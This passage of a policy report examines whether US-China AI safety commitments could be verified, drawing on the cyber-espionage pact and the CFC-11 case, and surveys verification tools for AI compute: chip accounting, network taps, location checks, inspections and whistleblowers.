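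The break-ins didn't stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups got into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. It is hard to say how many of these break-ins broke the agreement, which covered only commercial theft. One group, for example, collected files on navigation software, which could help a Chinese company or the Chinese military.

American officials later concluded that China had broken its promise. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement. A month later, the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war. China may have stopped complying because relations had deteriorated, or it may never have meant to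 comply for long.

FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and a hacker who has become better at hiding looks like one who has stopped. Still, hacking leaves traces on the victim's computers, so the United States could gather evidence without China's permission. A Chinese developer that skipped a safety test would leave no such traces on American computers.

### The gas that came back

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries reported that they had ended CFC production by the start of 2010. The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. In 2018, scientists announced that someone was probably making the gas again.

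Researchers used wind data to trace the gas to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere. Thirteen remote stations measure the gas around the world, and two stations in South Korea and Japan also pick up polluted air from eastern China. Emissions of two related chemicals rose and fell in a similar pattern, which suggested new production rather than leaks from old products.

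| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The studies and investigations led the Chinese government to crack down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) says only that reporting and action by industry and government were "perhaps" responsible for the decline. Emissions from eastern China were already lower in 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the announcement. Nobody has located the sources of the remaining emissions, because the network of stations has gaps.

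The case shows that Beijing can enforce an international promise against its own companies when foreigners have good evidence. But this promise was easy to enforce, because the offenders seem to have been insulating-foam factories that the state had little to gain from protecting. The state would have more reason to protect a secret training run if it belonged to one of China's most valued companies or to the state itself.

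About five years also passed between the first sign of trouble and a public announcement. The illegal foam will leak for years, but the damage to the ozone layer is probably small. Five years would be far too slow for AI, because a secretly trained model could help build its successor long before anyone found it.

Above all, CFC-11 drifts across borders, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, notes that nuclear treaties also depend on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

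### How reliable does the United States look from Beijing?

Chinese officials also have reason to doubt an American promise, because American policy on AI and chips keeps changing. An order President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China.

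Talks on AI have been no steadier. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing and that chips with American export licences still weren't moving to China. The governments agreed on their incident channel a week later. By early December, Congress was close to passing a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200 (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

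None of these chip controls broke a promise about AI safety, and a government may restrict sales to a rival while keeping its word on other things. The harder problem for Beijing is whether an American president can do what he promises. If Trump offered Blackwell chips in return for safety tests, the ban would stop him from supplying the chips. If he promised by executive order that American developers would delay training, his successor could cancel the order as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's. A law would be more convincing because Congress would have to repeal it, but no federal law requires such a delay.

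Some Chinese scholars also doubt that American safety standards are really about safety. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy. Dong points out that American institutions write most of the standards, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to depend more on political alliances than on safety records. This argument does less to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their own models. Dong also accepts that a Chinese pledge without outside checks gives Washington little reassurance.

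Vice President JD Vance has the same doubt about China that Beijing has about the United States. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* recounts that when he was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Dong thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust to develop first. The Cold War powers didn't trust each other, so they checked compliance with satellites, seismic sensors and inspections.

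### What an outsider could see

Some safety measures are much easier to check than others. Suppose the United States and China both promised not to let companies publish the weights of any model that can carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network. Testers in each country could download a new model from the other on the day its weights were published and try it. They would probably catch a violation within weeks. Nobody could recall the weights by then, but the other country would know that the promise had been broken.

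Testers can also question a closed model through its online service, which shows them how the service behaves on that day. The developer might recognise the testers' accounts and give them a safer version, or loosen the filters after the testing ends.

The claims in a model card are hard to confirm. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests and look for large differences, but they can't tell whether the developer ran the others as described or left out a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims for still resting on tests by the developers themselves or by assessors they choose. That criticism applies equally to Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the testers DeepSeek hired. An internal test whose result isn't published may leave no evidence outside the company.

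A delay in training is almost as hard to see. When Anthropic postpones a run until January, its chips can serve customers or run experiments instead, so its data centres may use as much electricity as before. Its staff and evaluators would know if it broke its promise, but an official in Beijing would have to rely on their account. OpenAI's halt in September was nearly half over before the public heard of it. A two-week delay could therefore end before the other side had decided whether it was real.

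Whether a promise can be checked also depends on its wording. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. Nobody can check a promise to "train responsibly", but it is at least possible to check a promise to start no training run above a certain size before 1 March, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity.

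### Accounting for the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer used its declared computing power as it said it did, and that it has no other large supply.

Take Heron AI, the invented developer in Chengdu, and suppose it declares 10,000 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice Heron gets 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips can perform:

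10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

If Heron reports training runs and customer services that add up to 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a third of its capacity is unaccounted for. It may have left chips idle or trained something it didn't report. Inspectors could use power meters to tell which, since busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones.

Heron could also report the right total but lie about what the chips were doing. To catch this, inspectors could attach network taps to the cables between its chips, which would record a short code, or fingerprint, of the data passing through. Heron would then give its training code and data to a small, secure computing cluster that both governments had approved. The cluster would repeat a few randomly chosen minutes of the work and check whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would learn whether the report was true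 without seeing Heron's model.

Checking is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so an honest developer might fail. China and the United States also have little reason to trust monitoring hardware designed in the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore explores how to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust.

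The table compares the main methods, drawing mostly on Baker and colleagues and on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

| Method | What it would show | What it would miss | How far it had come by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of computing power | What a developer says it ran | False reports and undeclared chips | Simple to introduce, but no US-China agreement requires it |
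| Records made by the chips | Which software and data a chip used | Chips without the features, or with hidden flaws | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably get around them |
| Network taps and power meters | Whether a data centre's activity fits its reports | Data centres without the devices | Small pilots |
| Location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | What it is doing, and chips that are switched off | A basic prototype on Nvidia's H100 |
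| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Buildings that inspectors don't know about | In use for export controls |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false reports | Projects with a few loyal staff | Ready to set up, with uncertain results |

These methods can confirm that Heron trained the model it declared and tested that same model, but none of them shows that the model is safe. Governments would still have to choose tests that detect the dangers they care about.

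### Finding and visiting the chips

Location checks work because signals take time to travel. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip sends back an answer that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time is at most 100 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A smuggler could interfere with the servers, or delay a chip's answers to hide its position.

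American politicians want to use this technology to stop chip smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The semiconductor industry's trade association called its requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A mutual agreement would need more than this, because China would want to know where American developers keep their chips and is unlikely to accept Nvidia's servers as a neutral source. Chinese-made chips would also need their own system.

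Inspectors can learn more by visiting, but a company can stage what they see. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly sent the real servers away and showed inspectors fake ones with copied serial-number stickers. One of them is accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can reduce the risk by checking identities and testing that the machines work. Video inspections are cheaper, but a company could use AI to fake the footage.

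Inspections of declared sites can also create false confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on such sites, and Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if inspectors could visit only declared data centres.

Inspection would have to work in both directions. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to let inspectors chosen by Beijing, or at least by a body that Beijing trusts, into buildings that hold their most valuable secrets. American companies now spend heavily to keep Chinese spies away from those secrets. Techniques that check a calculation without revealing its data could reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy, but someone would still have to install and guard the equipment.

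### The data centre that nobody declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider hidden data centres the weakest point of any agreement that limits computing power. Governments can track new chips fairly well because few companies make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It found the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for large facilities.

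Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips of the H100 class. Heron's cluster would be at that limit. In 90 days it could do more computing than outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. Frontier models now need far more. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take Heron's cluster about four years, so training such a model quickly and in secret would require a much larger site or many small ones. But smaller experiments can also advance AI, and each improvement in training methods lets a hidden site achieve more.

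According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective means of detecting covert projects. A large training run needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might disclose it. The agreement could promise them money and protection, and let them report to an international body.

That protection seems unlikely to work in China, where the state could treat such a report as espionage. An American engineer who gave a company's secrets to a body with Chinese members might also face prosecution. Each country would have to change its laws to allow reports limited to violations. Automation would also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, because a secret project that uses AI to do its research needs fewer people.

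No single method would be enough, but several together could discourage cheating. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network taps, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret run, and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88% (1 − 0.7^6). With only the last three, which need no new hardware, it would be 66%. The true figures are unknown, and the layers would not be fully independent in practice, because a government that silences whistleblowers would also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

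### How long until the tools are ready?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. IFP, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and says most of the promising ideas aren't yet working prototypes.

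Some monitoring equipment already exists. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with repeated calculations. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its successes and its failures. Amodo builds these tools and would benefit from more spending on them, but it doesn't present them as finished. A frontier data centre can have thousands of racks, and a system that works on one rack may not withstand a state's attempts to deceive it.

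Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The early stages would be cheap by the industry's standards. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP also proposes contests in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated.

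Washington and Beijing could start with promises that need none of this equipment, such as limits on publishing weights and tests of released models by both countries' laboratories. But IFP expects that a reliable joint halt to training today would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. A shutdown is easy to see, but it would also cut off the hospitals, programmers and other customers who use the models running there.
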